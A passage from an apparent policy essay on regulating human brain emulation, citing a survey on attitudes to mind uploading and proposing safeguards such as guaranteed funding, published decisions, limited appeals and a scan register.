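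Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 English speakers a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy his brain into a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated their approval of what he did on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Belief about life after death | Number of people | Average approval |
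|---|---|---|
| No afterlife | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| Some form of afterlife | 340 | 3.91 |

People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less. The analysis was exploratory. About two-thirds of the people recruited were atheists or agnostics, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population.

The number of believers in an afterlife on a citizens' panel would probably affect the result less than its organisers might expect, because believers in the sample were close to neutral. The average across the whole sample is about 4.2. If 70% of the panel were believers and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the average would be about 4.1.

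The survey is much less useful for judging the example protocol. The scientist in its story chose to upload himself, the upload worked, and nobody experimented on him afterwards. A committee would want to know what people think about waking three copies of a dead woman and giving two of them Alzheimer's disease, which the survey didn't cover.

A consultation also has to explain the science without promoting it. Pașca's team has linked four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told KIOS that this sounds disturbing until you learn that the cells lack the circuitry to feel pain. People need to hear facts like that before they give an opinion. But the scientists who wrote in October 2022 that worries about organoid consciousness were unfounded wanted to spread their explanations to prevent "unjustified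 barriers to research", which is campaigning rather than consultation. Participants should hear from people who oppose the experiment as well as from those who support it.

The public should help write the general rules, such as which purposes could justify waking a copy and whether anyone may ever run one faster than normal. But they shouldn't vote on a particular copy. If most people came to believe that copies have no souls, that would be a good reason for them not to become donors, but their belief wouldn't reduce a copy's fear.

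### Protecting the authority from pressure

Even a well-designed authority can give in to a minister or a rich company. Four safeguards would make that harder, though each has drawbacks.

**Separate funding.** An authority funded by application fees depends on its applicants. If it costs $5 million a year to run and only one company wants to emulate people, that company pays the whole bill, and refusing it a licence might mean closing the authority. Parliament could instead guarantee the budget in advance. The Asilomar participants wanted funding committed for five to ten years, which would cost $25 million to $50 million here. That is a lot to spend on a technology that may be decades away, so it would make sense to start with a few people inside an existing regulator and expand the unit once mouse emulation works.

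The authority should publish each decision, how the members voted, and why any of them disagreed. A panel would think harder about approving 12 test runs on a possibly conscious brain if it had to explain in public why they were acceptable. But published reasons can reveal trade secrets or the donor's identity, and redacting these details takes time. Laboratories can also learn from past decisions which words to use in their applications, and some good people will refuse to serve if they expect abuse from disappointed patients. The authority could keep the donor's name and the details of the software private while still publishing the number of copies, their speed, and what happens to them.

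A laboratory should be able to appeal only if the authority misread the law, ignored evidence or had a biased member. If the appeal succeeded, a new panel would rehear the application. Ministers should not be able to overturn a refusal because the project is prestigious or a rival country is ahead. The drawback is that a cautious panel might wrongly refuse an application, and patients would wait longer for a treatment. Some people will also call this limit on ministers undemocratic, since elected politicians answer to voters and the panel doesn't. But legislators could still change the rules for all laboratories after an open debate, as long as they didn't make an exception for one.

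Anyone who makes a scan detailed enough to emulate a whole human brain should have to register it, along with what the donor agreed to, where every copy is, and each time somebody runs it. A company that rents out computers could then check a licence number in a minute, which would make a forged approval much less useful. Scans of small pieces of brain tissue wouldn't need to be registered. The register would be expensive to keep accurate, and thieves could use it to find scans, so the public version should leave out names and locations. Intelligence agencies will want an exemption, but they should have to register too, in a closed section that the authority's security-cleared inspectors can read, since even fewer people are looking out for a secret copy. Registration would make an unregistered scan illegal before anybody had run it, though it wouldn't catch a laboratory determined to hide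 one.
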